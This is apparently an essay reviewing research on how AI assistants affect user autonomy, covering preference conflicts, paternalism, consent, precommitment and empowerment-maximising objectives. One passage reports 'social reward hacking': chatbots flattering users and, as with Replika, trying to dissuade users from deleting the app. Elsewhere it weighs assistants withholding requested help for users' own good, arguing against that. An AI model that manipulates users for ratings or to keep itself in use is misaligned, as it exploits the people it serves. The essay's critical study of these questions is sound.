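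There are other reasons to be careful with the ratings. Most conversations never get one, and people who rate may differ from those who don't. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked the assistant's help with a cover letter and not noticed that it told her to leave her husband. She also had no other reply to compare it with, and might have been even happier with an assistant that asked what she thought before giving its opinion.

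The classifier makes mistakes too. It agreed with human graders to within one level more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so it could still often confuse mild cases with moderate ones. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the topic, though, because Sharma and colleagues found it in every domain they checked.

The standard preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had little effect on the share of disempowering replies, even on prompts they had picked from 3,600 candidates as the most likely to draw such replies. This was so even though a preference model trained on human ratings might favour disempowering replies if users like them.

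One possible reason is that the researchers had trained this model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. The grader was also noisy, and sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". So the test gives no sign that preference models either push assistants strongly towards disempowerment or protect users from it.

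### Four explanations

People say they fear losing their abilities, yet they are using AI more and often approve of conversations in which it thinks or decides for them. There are at least four ways to explain this.

People may not value autonomy and competence very much. On this view, people can say in a survey that they worry about deskilling without giving anything up, and their thumbs-up ratings show what they really care about. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A critic can reply that people in laboratory experiments pay to keep making their own choices, and that a thumbs-up doesn't show what anyone would give up for autonomy.

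People may value autonomy and competence but be short-sighted. Someone who asks for a finished message gets it immediately, and any harm comes later. This explanation fits well with the users who sent such a message and regretted it almost at once. But regret after a quarrel may have as much to do with how the other person reacted as with who wrote the message.

Perhaps people don't notice what they are losing. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who adopted false beliefs kept them, and such conversations got good ratings. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes people who treated an AI system's reasoning as a guide to the "correct" answer in moral decisions, but didn't feel that they had given up any agency. They may have been right, since someone who changes her mind because of a good argument hasn't necessarily lost anything.

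Finally, people may value autonomy and competence only in some domains. An illustrator may want to draw her own pictures but let AI handle her invoices. The surveys by Wheeler and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues support this, since answers varied a great deal between tasks. The ratings fit less well, because if people cared about deciding for themselves in their relationships but not in their code, we would expect them to give disempowering conversations about relationships low ratings, and they don't seem to.

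A single experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would first record which decisions and skills people wanted to keep. They would then randomly assign each person an assistant that either does as much as possible or leaves more to the user, keeping the quality of the results as similar as they could. A month later, participants would rate their assistant. They would then see how they now perform unaided and how their recent choices compare with what they had said they wanted to keep, and rate the assistant again. Finally, everyone would choose an assistant for the following month and could lock in that choice.

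| If people … | Ratings of the assistant that does more, once they see the comparison | Choice for the following month |
|---|---|---|
| don't much value autonomy or competence | Stay high | The one that does more |
| value them but are short-sighted | Change little, because they already knew the cost | The one that leaves more to them, locked in |
| don't notice the loss | Fall | The one that leaves more to them, but only if they have seen the comparison |
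| value them only in some domains | Fall only in those domains | Different assistants for different tasks |

The option to lock in a choice matters because people who know they will give in under pressure have a reason to use it, while people who have noticed no loss, or don't care, do not.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to show people what they gained from using AI, such as the hours they saved, alongside their test scores. A bad score upsets almost anyone, so showing it alone could create the regret the researchers were trying to measure. Answers would probably also differ between people, and an average could hide the split between those who want to delegate everything and those who are horrified by what they have lost.

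Even a month may be too short, because many skills fade slowly, but over a longer period what people want may change. A trainee programmer who hasn't written her own code for three years may have stopped caring whether she can, and her ratings would then look like those of someone who never cared. The record of what she wanted at the start would show that she used to care, but not whether she had lost something she valued or simply changed her mind.

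## When a person's preferences conflict, which should an AI system follow?

Suppose the trainee programmer tells her AI assistant on Sunday that she wants to learn to code properly. On Monday night, with work due in the morning, she asks it for a finished program. The assistant can't follow both wishes, so its designers need to decide which one takes priority.

### Three routes from values to design

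The designers could aim to satisfy her preferences. The assistant would then weigh her wishes to learn, to decide for herself and to get some sleep by how much she cares about each. If she mostly cares about the deadline, the assistant writes the program. This approach doesn't protect the autonomy of someone who doesn't care about it at all.

They could aim to promote her well-being instead. According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy and competence whether or not they want them. If that is right, the assistant may have a reason to withhold the program even if she has never said she wants to learn.

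Or they could aim to respect her as a person. Her autonomy then limits what others may do to her, but nobody has to maximize it. The assistant must not deceive, pressure or overrule her, even if doing so would make her more autonomous in the long run. But it has no general duty to make her a better programmer.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, which gives them a reason to ask before they act. He understands objectives as preferences about how one's whole future life goes. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, replies with the case of a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. Wright worries that Russell's machine would decide she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into it. A machine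 built on Immanuel Kant's ethics would first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear.

Russell's defenders can answer that the machine would count the patient's dislike of manipulation, since that is a preference too. But her other preferences could then outweigh it. If the treatment is worth 10 points to her and being pressured is worth minus 6, a machine that maximises the total will pressure her into accepting it. If being pressured were worth minus 12, the machine would still pressure her once a treatment worth more than 12 points became available. For a Kantian, a larger benefit to her doesn't make the pressure any more acceptable.

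Kant himself had a narrower idea of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that he thought people who act on whims and inclinations, without asking whether they ought to, are not governing themselves. A designer could use this view to dismiss Monday's request as a whim. Wright avoids this by telling the machine to respect the patient's will even when she is being irrational.

Laitinen and Sahlgren apply the idea of respect to machines that have no conscience. A clock has no duty to show the time, but people ought to be able to read the time from it. Likewise, they argue, an AI system ought not to pursue its main aim at the expense of people's autonomy, and designers and others responsible for the system have a duty to ensure that it doesn't.

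Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across situations. They propose that developers train general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Developers already do something like this implicitly, they argue, because the raters who help train assistants mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

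On their account, a good assistant helps a person make an informed decision when a choice is hard, and stays agnostic about which option is best. It doesn't try to optimise anyone's life. But they also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which doesn't settle what the assistant should do for the trainee on Monday night. Her values may favour learning, while respect for her autonomy may favour doing what she asks.

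### What Monday's choice reveals

The trainee chooses the finished program, but that may not show that she prefers it overall. Suppose practising takes 4 points of effort on the day and brings her 6 points of benefit later. Suppose also that she is present-biased and counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When she chooses, the benefit of practising then counts for only 3 points, less than the effort, so she takes the finished program even though practising would bring her more benefit than effort.

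On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit are still to come, and practising looks worthwhile:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 4) = 1$$

On Monday, she faces the effort immediately, and practising looks like a loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 - 4 = -1$$

So she plans to practise and then delegates, though she has learned nothing new about the task. With an effort of 4, this happens whenever the later benefit is between 4 and 8. Below 4, she wouldn't have planned to practise, and above 8, she would still practise on Monday. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often reverse their plans in this way as the moment of choice approaches.

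Asking how much she would give up doesn't settle which preference is stronger. On Sunday, she would give up at most 1 point to make sure she practises the next day, and on Monday she would give up the same amount to get out of it.

Other people would also delegate on Monday, for quite different reasons:

| The trainee … | On Sunday, she plans to | On Monday, she chooses to |
|---|---|---|
| is present-biased | practise | delegate |
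| isn't biased, but expects a benefit of only 3 | delegate | delegate |
| isn't biased, but is so exhausted on Monday that practising costs her 7 | practise | delegate |

If an assistant has only Monday's choice to go on, it can't distinguish any of these cases. If it also has her plan from Sunday, it can rule out the case where she never thought practice was worth it, but it still can't distinguish present bias from exhaustion. That difference matters a great deal because she may regret stopping if she is biased, but is right to stop if she is exhausted.

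AI researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people pick better options more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this isn't enough because people's errors are systematic. Random slips would not make the trainee favour practice every Sunday and delegation every Monday. An AI system would infer that she prefers practice if it learned from her Sunday choices, and delegation if it learned from her Monday choices.

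A more realistic model could include present bias, but researchers would have to know how strong the bias is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that people's behaviour reveals little about this. Even researchers who strongly favour simple explanations of behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people systematically try to get what they don't want.

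She formed Sunday's preference calmly, but she also formed it without feeling the effort, and people who plan for their future selves can ask too much of them. Her calm is therefore not enough reason to treat that preference as the real one. Deciding between the two preferences requires a view about which self has authority, and that view can't be derived from her choices.

### Users who can't stop

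These conflicts can mislead even a company that wants its users to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, someone scrolling through items on an online platform has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Whenever an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing how the impulsive side will behave.

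Each item is worth $v$ on average as long as she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ to her elsewhere. After each item, there is a chance $q$ that she is still interested. There is also a chance $p$ that the item appeals to her impulsive side. On average, she sees $1/(1-q)$ items while she is interested and another $p/(1-p)$ only because she can't stop. As long as the visit is worth her while, this gives

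$$\text{items seen} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table applies these formulas to a made-up user with $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and, except in the last row, $q = 0.8$.

| Content | Items seen | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| No pull on her impulsive side ($p = 0$) | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull ($p = 0.5$) | 6 | 4 |
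| Strong pull ($p = 0.8$) | 9 | 1 |
| The strongest pull she will put up with ($p = 5/6$) | 10 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer ($q = 0.9$) | 10 | 10 |

A company that only counts items would be equally pleased with the last two rows, though she gets nothing from one visit and 10 points from the other. If the company makes the content any harder to put down than in the fourth row, she quits altogether, much as some of the heaviest users of social media delete their accounts. The company would therefore see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

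Content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad for people, though, because it may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If each item's value rises with its pull, so that $v = 2 + p$, her net benefit peaks at about 6.5 when $p$ is about 0.55. A company that optimized for engagement would raise $p$ further, to about 0.9, where her net benefit would be back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model can't prove that Sunday's preference should win. They also modeled feeds, and engagement may be misleading in a different way when people use an assistant. An assistant that gives the trainee a finished program ends the conversation quickly, while one that teaches her keeps her typing for an hour. Her impulsive side could therefore prefer the shorter sessions.

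The time people spend with an assistant and their thumbs-up clicks are hard to interpret without knowing why they stayed or clicked. This includes conversations in which they let the assistant think for them.

### When the assistant changes what people want

So far, the trainee's preferences have changed from day to day, but the assistant has not influenced them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people who feel they have a relationship with an AI system will increasingly form their preferences through it. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person's social and emotional life influence each other.

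"Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" warns of "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what people want. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of people's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and a companion chatbot trying to dissuade its user from deleting the app, as Replika's chatbots have done. Training a system for approval may be enough to produce this behavior, even if nobody intends it.

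Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person, which they match to the three needs of self-determination theory:

- **Present and future selves (competence).** Should an assistant serve what someone wants now or challenge her for the sake of what she could become?
- **Self and system (autonomy).** How can she make choices that are authentically her own while the system keeps influencing what she wants?
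- **AI and human relationships (relatedness).** How should she balance an AI companion's comfort against her need for other people?

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that most research on how people respond to sociable machines comes from single sessions. They don't claim to resolve these conflicts. For the first conflict, they suggest "friction by design", obstacles that steer people away from AI help so that their abilities don't decline. They also say an assistant could use evidence and rational argument to help someone change her behaviour, "if this is sought by the user". Whether they would apply this condition to friction as well is important but less clear.

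Kanwal and Tran go further and treat alignment as a problem of governing how people's preferences develop. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, all of which can conflict. They want AI systems to keep people's values coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, in a way that people endorse on reflection. They note that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially if they had no strong preference before. If so, the trainee may come to like delegating a little more each time she does it.

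Designers can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't mean designers should decide how people's values ought to develop. Many users would be alarmed to hear that a company was trying to do this.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose the assistant refuses the trainee's request on Monday and offers her a hint instead, explaining that it wants to support her autonomy. She is an adult who knows she learns less when she delegates, and she has decided that the deadline matters more tonight. Despite its aim, the assistant has violated her autonomy, because autonomy includes deciding for herself how to spend her evening.

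Laitinen and Sahlgren say that an AI system should not interfere with a person's decision about what is best for her, but also that it should discourage her from willingly deferring to it instead of forming her own judgement. These two norms conflict when she has decided that deferring is best for her, because a system that does more than mildly discourage her then interferes with her decision.

The objection is stronger if designers justify the refusal by appealing to what she "really" wants. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who believe in a "real" self wiser than the person in front of them can ignore what she says and coerce her while claiming to set her free. Designers can do this sincerely, because people who build software often enjoyed learning to program and may find it easy to believe that everyone would be glad to have struggled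 through it. They can then treat any protest from the trainee as further evidence of her present bias, so nothing she says could show them they were wrong.

The burden would also fall unequally. Suppose an assistant asks a question before answering each of 20 requests a day, and each reply takes the user 30 words. Replying would take ten minutes a day for someone who types 60 words a minute, but an hour for someone with a disability who types ten words a minute with an eye tracker. A parent who gets home from a night shift, or a person with chronic fatigue, may have no energy left for self-development. The assistant usually can't tell who these people are, and making them disclose an illness to get a direct answer would be humiliating.

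Disabled people have long had to argue against the idea behind such a design. Activists in the independent living movement, which began in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, insist that being independent means deciding how one lives, not doing everything unaided. A man who needs someone else to dress him can still decide what to wear, and he often exercises his autonomy by delegating.

A defender of friction can reply that no alternative is neutral, because an assistant that always hands over the finished program also shapes its users, in the other direction. This is true, but it justifies much less than refusing to provide the program. Offering a hint first, with the full program one click away, influences the trainee but leaves the decision to her. The objection to friction is therefore very strong against withholding help that a competent adult has asked for, but much weaker against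 a default that she can easily change.

### What she would want on reflection

One reply is that the assistant should follow the preference the trainee would endorse if she were well informed and thought it over. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives a case where this is clearly right. A man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks others may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

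But Mill adds that if the bridge is only at risk of collapsing, one should warn the man and let him decide. The trainee likewise faces only a risk of losing a skill she would later miss, so Mill's rule supports telling her about that risk and then writing the program.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. Such preferences help when someone's preferences change because she has learned something. But a trainee who has stopped caring about programming after years of delegating may be no better or worse informed than before. What she would want on reflection then depends on whether her earlier or current self is reflecting.

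Even a correct prediction of what someone would prefer on reflection may not justify acting on it. Alignment researchers have discussed an imaginary creature that hates every moment of its existence but sincerely believes that it loves life, and would need a very long time to discover its mistake. A machine that acted on what the creature would prefer on reflection would kill it. Most people would want the machine to do no more than talk to the creature, presumably because the creature has not yet concluded for itself that it would rather die.

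Whoever builds the model that predicts what a user would want on reflection decides what the user gets, and the method fails when the builder's own ideals end up in the model. Designers can limit the damage by using these predictions only to choose what the assistant points out. If the assistant predicts that a trainee will regret delegating a task, it can say so and then do what she asks.

### Informed consent

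The assistant could instead act only on what the user understands and agrees to. One informal proposal describes a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants it to act and understands the consequences. It may suggest discussing how to work together, but it won't steer the conversation towards her private life, even if that would help it serve her better, because she hasn't agreed to that.

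Under this proposal, the user decides case by case. But she can't explicitly consent to every movement of a robot's arm, so the robot has to infer some of her consent. If it knows that she takes cream in her coffee, it should just add the cream. Inferring consent, however, requires working out what she believes and wants, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid, as the person who made it concedes.

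For the trainee, the "informed" part is also hard. The assistant can tell her that people in experiments often learned less when AI did the work, but it can't tell her how much less she will learn by delegating tonight. If it repeats the warning every evening, she will soon stop reading it.

Consent raises a deeper problem when one side is much more powerful. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how a babysitter could respect a child's wishes if he knew exactly what the child would notice, feel and say in any situation he set up. He could produce any sign of consent he relied on, perhaps without meaning to. Today's assistants can't predict adults nearly that well, but an assistant that knows which wording makes someone say yes already has some of this power, so the person's yes is worth less.

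### Rules that users set in advance

The trainee could tell the assistant on Sunday to give her only hints until Friday. If it refuses to write her program on Monday, it is following her own instruction, so the charge of paternalism is much weaker.

Some people do want to restrict their own future choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those who got the offer, 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group that got the offer than in the control group, so such restrictions can help people save. But most customers didn't take up the offer. If users of an AI system responded the same way to a similar option, the developer's default, or its written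 rules on reliance, would still decide for most of them.

This method lets the user decide in advance, but it fails when she didn't foresee what Monday would be like. If she is exhausted, the rule she set on Sunday forces her to do something that isn't worth it. But if she can cancel the rule instantly, it won't help her when she is merely present-biased.

A short waiting period could in principle handle both cases. Suppose the trainee must cancel at least an hour before she would start practising, and that an hour is long enough for the effort not to feel immediate. A present-biased trainee then counts both the benefit and the effort at half their value, so she compares a benefit of 3 with an effort of 2 and keeps the rule. For an exhausted trainee, practising takes an effort of 7 and brings a benefit of 6, so she cancels whether or not she halves both.

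An hour's delay may not suit everyone, and someone whose program is due in 20 minutes can't wait that long. Users would therefore need to choose the delay themselves and be able to skip it in an emergency. Some will skip it when there is no emergency, but that is acceptable if the alternative is for a company to decide whose emergencies count.

### Choices that people can take back

Kumar argues that respecting someone means giving her room to object, to change her mind and to notice things she couldn't have anticipated. On this view, an assistant may do a great deal for people as long as they can undo it. It can draft the man's message to his brother but let the man send it, and keep his own first attempt in case he prefers it.

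The person herself decides after seeing the result. This works well for files and drafts, but not for a message that the brother has already read. It also works badly for skills. The trainee can restore any earlier version of her program, but not the skill she might have gained from a year of practice, which she lost over many evenings of delegation rather than in any single one.

A related idea is to limit paternalism by keeping as many outcomes as possible within people's reach, without taking any view about what is good for them. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count. If an assistant cuts up an apple for a person, she has more pieces to choose from but can no longer have the apple whole. Whether her options have grown depends on which of them matter, and an assistant that decides this is no longer neutral about what is good for her.

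None of the four replies works in every case. An adult who asks for a finished program should usually get it, with a warning if she may not know the risk. If she set a rule beforehand, the assistant has good reason to follow it, provided she can cancel it. What she would want on reflection is too uncertain to justify a refusal, though it can help the assistant decide what to tell her.

### Can someone autonomously give up autonomy?

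If respect means doing what people freely ask for, it is harder to say how to respect someone who freely asks to stop making decisions. Mill thought that the law should not enforce an extreme version of this request, a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, although he opposed almost all interference with choices that affect only the person who makes them. He argued that the reason for leaving people alone is their liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it in a single act, so freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

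In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from this the general principle that one may interfere with a person only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. The principle is plausible for slavery because the slave loses nearly everything and can't get out. But almost every choice closes off some options. A woman who becomes a surgeon will probably never be a concert pianist, and nobody should stop her for the sake of her wider freedom. So a designer can't justify withholding the trainee's program just because she would have more options later if she could code.

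Ordinary delegation is very different. People let an accountant file their taxes, follow a mountain guide's orders in a storm or leave all the cooking to a spouse. They choose these helpers for reasons they understand, the arrangement covers only part of their lives, and they can end it. Few people would say a climber loses her autonomy by stopping when her guide tells her to. Mill himself accepted that life constantly requires people to agree to limits on their freedom.

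Some cases fall in between. Catholic monks and nuns vow obedience for life, and many people consider this a legitimate use of freedom even if they would never do it themselves. But before the final vow, Church law requires at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows, so that people know what obedience is like before they commit to it for life.

By these standards, a man who lets an assistant handle his family correspondence is much closer to the climber than to the slave. He can take the task back whenever he likes, and refusing to help him would treat him as less competent than he is. Someone who wants to hand her whole life to a better decision-maker is a harder case, because she may keep no part of it under her own control and so have no basis for judging how the arrangement is going.

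The right to leave can also lose its value while remaining formally intact. After ten years, the man may no longer know what his relatives care about, and his sister may be used to letters that he couldn't write. He is still free to dismiss the assistant, but doing so would be much harder than in the first month. If the company then doubles its price or changes how the assistant writes, he may feel he has to accept. Mill's argument has some force here even though the man never signed anything like a slave contract. It gives the company a reason to keep it easy to leave, for instance by letting him take his letters and the assistant's notes with him, but not a reason to make him write the letters himself.

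## Can human autonomy be made the objective that an AI system maximises?

If an assistant can't tell whether the trainee really wants what she planned on Sunday or what she asked for on Monday, it could try to leave her able to do either. Researchers have turned this idea of keeping people's options open into objectives that an AI system can maximise. Most of these objectives measure how much influence a person has over what happens next, which is only part of directing one's own life.

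The main alternative is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn this from her behaviour while helping her. If she walks to the kitchen every morning, it might infer that she wants coffee and start making some.

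This works well when the robot guesses right. But *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that an assistance game assumes the person has a true utility function, a measure of how much she values each outcome, and that the robot can identify it. The robot may not be able to identify the trainee's utility function from her behaviour, because present bias and exhaustion can lead her to the same choice. An assistant that only keeps her options open doesn't need to know what she wants, though it still needs to know how the world works.

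### Influence, measured in bits

The standard measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who called it empowerment. They defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the state of the world some steps later. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the person's actions are the message that goes in, and the later state of the world is the message that comes out:

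$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

$A$ is her actions, $S'$ is the later state, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over her actions.

If a person can reliably bring about any one of $k$ outcomes, her empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. In a corridor with four doors to four different rooms, she has 2 bits. She has 0 if all the doors lead to the same room, or if every door leads to a random room, because her choice then has no effect on where she ends up. Two buttons that produce the labelled outcome 90% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, give her about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they were fully reliable.

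Du and colleagues (2020) gave an assistant the goal of increasing someone else's empowerment instead of its own. Because empowerment is hard to compute exactly, they let a simulated person act at random and measured how widely scattered the end points were. Myers and colleagues (2024) measured the influence a person has through her actual behaviour, rather than the maximum influence she could have. They estimated this "effective empowerment" with contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to tell which actions and later states belong together. Both teams worked mostly with simple grids and video-game-like environments.

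### A coding assistant that stops before decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the one part that isn't what they intended. The researchers therefore trained an assistant to write only code that is easy to predict. Typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the program, so she loses little by letting the assistant do it.

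To build the training data, they took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the actual continuation was, token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They kept the longest continuation whose total surprise stayed below a threshold $\eta$:

$$-\log_2 P(\text{continuation}) < \eta$$

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

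| Token | Its probability | Probability of the text so far | Surprise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.30 bits |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 2.36 bits |

With a threshold of 1 bit, the continuation stops after the third token. The fourth token could easily have been something else, so the programmer gets to write it. The assistant then learns to imitate these shortened continuations, and nobody has to rate its suggestions.

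The result depends heavily on the threshold. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 bits in their simulations, which would stop this example after the second token, and 4 bits in their study with people, which would let all four tokens through.

The link to empowerment is an inequality. The influence of the next token on the text that follows can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\text{next}; \text{future}) = H(\text{next}) - H(\text{next} \mid \text{future}) \le H(\text{next})$$

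$H$ is entropy, the average surprise, so predictable text can't have much influence on average. Unpredictable text may not have much either. The researchers estimated the entropy from a single continuation, which they admit is rough.

In the study with people, 18 programmers each worked on a Python problem, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was a small language model trained by the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person versus 333), and they were about half as long. The programmers accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% versus 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted.

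These programmers evidently liked an assistant that held back. Their preference is weaker evidence that they valued making the decisions themselves, because a tool that interrupts less often is also less annoying. The study didn't include a comparison with a model trained simply to make short suggestions, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, it solved nearly three times as many (192% more) with the new assistant as with one trained in a more ordinary way. The researchers also used a score that starts at 1 for a correct program and falls with every token the programmer has to read or write. Writing one token counts as much as reading five, so a correct program that required reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 scores about 0.82. This makes sense for someone who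 only wants the program, but a trainee learns by writing code, which the score penalises.

Ellis and colleagues measured what people preferred, accepted and deleted. They report no later test without an assistant, so we don't know whether their method protects competence. It may not, because the rule depends on what a language model can predict, and a beginner may need to practise the very code that a model can easily predict. With a fixed threshold, the assistant would also take over more of the work as models improve, because better models will easily predict more code.

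Predictable choices can also be important. A bride's "I do" is highly predictable, but nobody else should say it for her. If the man writing to his brother types "I'm", the most likely next word may well be "sorry", so the rule could let the assistant decide whether to apologise, which is the decision he most needs to make himself. Ellis and colleagues expect their method to be useful for writing assistance and for agents that take predictable actions automatically, and this problem would matter more there than in code.

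### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave someone else with fewer, even if it has no information about that other person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to organise their own work.

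They tested this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goal squares. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and serve it. They then compared the bystander's influence when the assistant was trained and when it acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows the share in which the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with the random one.

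| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues report harm in 27–96% of environments, but that range combines 27–56% for empowerment with 49–96% for goal inference. They count any loss, however small, as harm, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm a bystander would score about 50%. By that standard, maximising the user's empowerment doesn't look especially bad in these grids, and it did much better than goal inference once the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate. The empowerment calculation already modelled the bystander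 as moving at random.

But the result depends heavily on the environment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 106. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained influence in 52% of those 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals as a result.

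These simulated worlds are tiny, and the bystanders in them never adapt. Real colleagues would complain or start booking rooms earlier. Even so, one of the mechanisms seems likely to carry over to real settings. In some layouts, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box where it is because freeing the bystander would do nothing for the user.

### Counting everyone's power

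Heitzig and Potham include everyone in the objective from the start. They begin with one person and a long list of goals she might have, where a goal is any set of states of the world that she might want to bring about. For each goal $g$, the system estimates $C_g$, the probability that she attains it if she tries, with a discount for delay. Her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The reliability parameter $\zeta$ has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can attain any of four goals with probability one half has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits, the same as someone who has only one possible outcome. If $\zeta$ were 1, the four uncertain goals would be worth as much as the two certain ones.

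Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for human error. Suppose a person picks the right option 88% of the time when she has two. In one model of error that Heitzig and Potham use, she would pick the right one 60% of the time from six options and 13% from fifty. Her power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and −0.22 with fifty. A system that maximises empowerment would offer her as many options as it could, whereas one that maximises her power would offer about six, which would suit the person facing fifty pension funds.

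The system would also sometimes ask her to confirm an order. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, asking once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

To combine several people's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

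where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 2 bits each give

$$P = -\log_2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 1$$

If one of them has 4 bits and the other has 0, the total number of bits is the same, but the score is much lower:

$$P = -\log_2\left(\tfrac{1}{16} + 1\right) \approx -0.09$$

An assistant that simply added up everyone's power would be indifferent between these cases.

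The 2026 paper allows any $\xi$ above 0. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), required $\xi$ to be at least 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0.

But gains to two other people can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. Three people with 1 bit each have a score of −0.58. If the system takes away one person's last choice and thereby raises the other two to 4 bits each, the score rises to −0.17. To rule out such trades when $k$ other people gain, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 10 for a thousand people and 20 for a million. Someone has to decide how many people's gains could justify taking away one person's last choice, because the mathematics doesn't determine that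 number.

The full objective also covers later times and uncertain futures. The system favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the score will probably miss something important about power.

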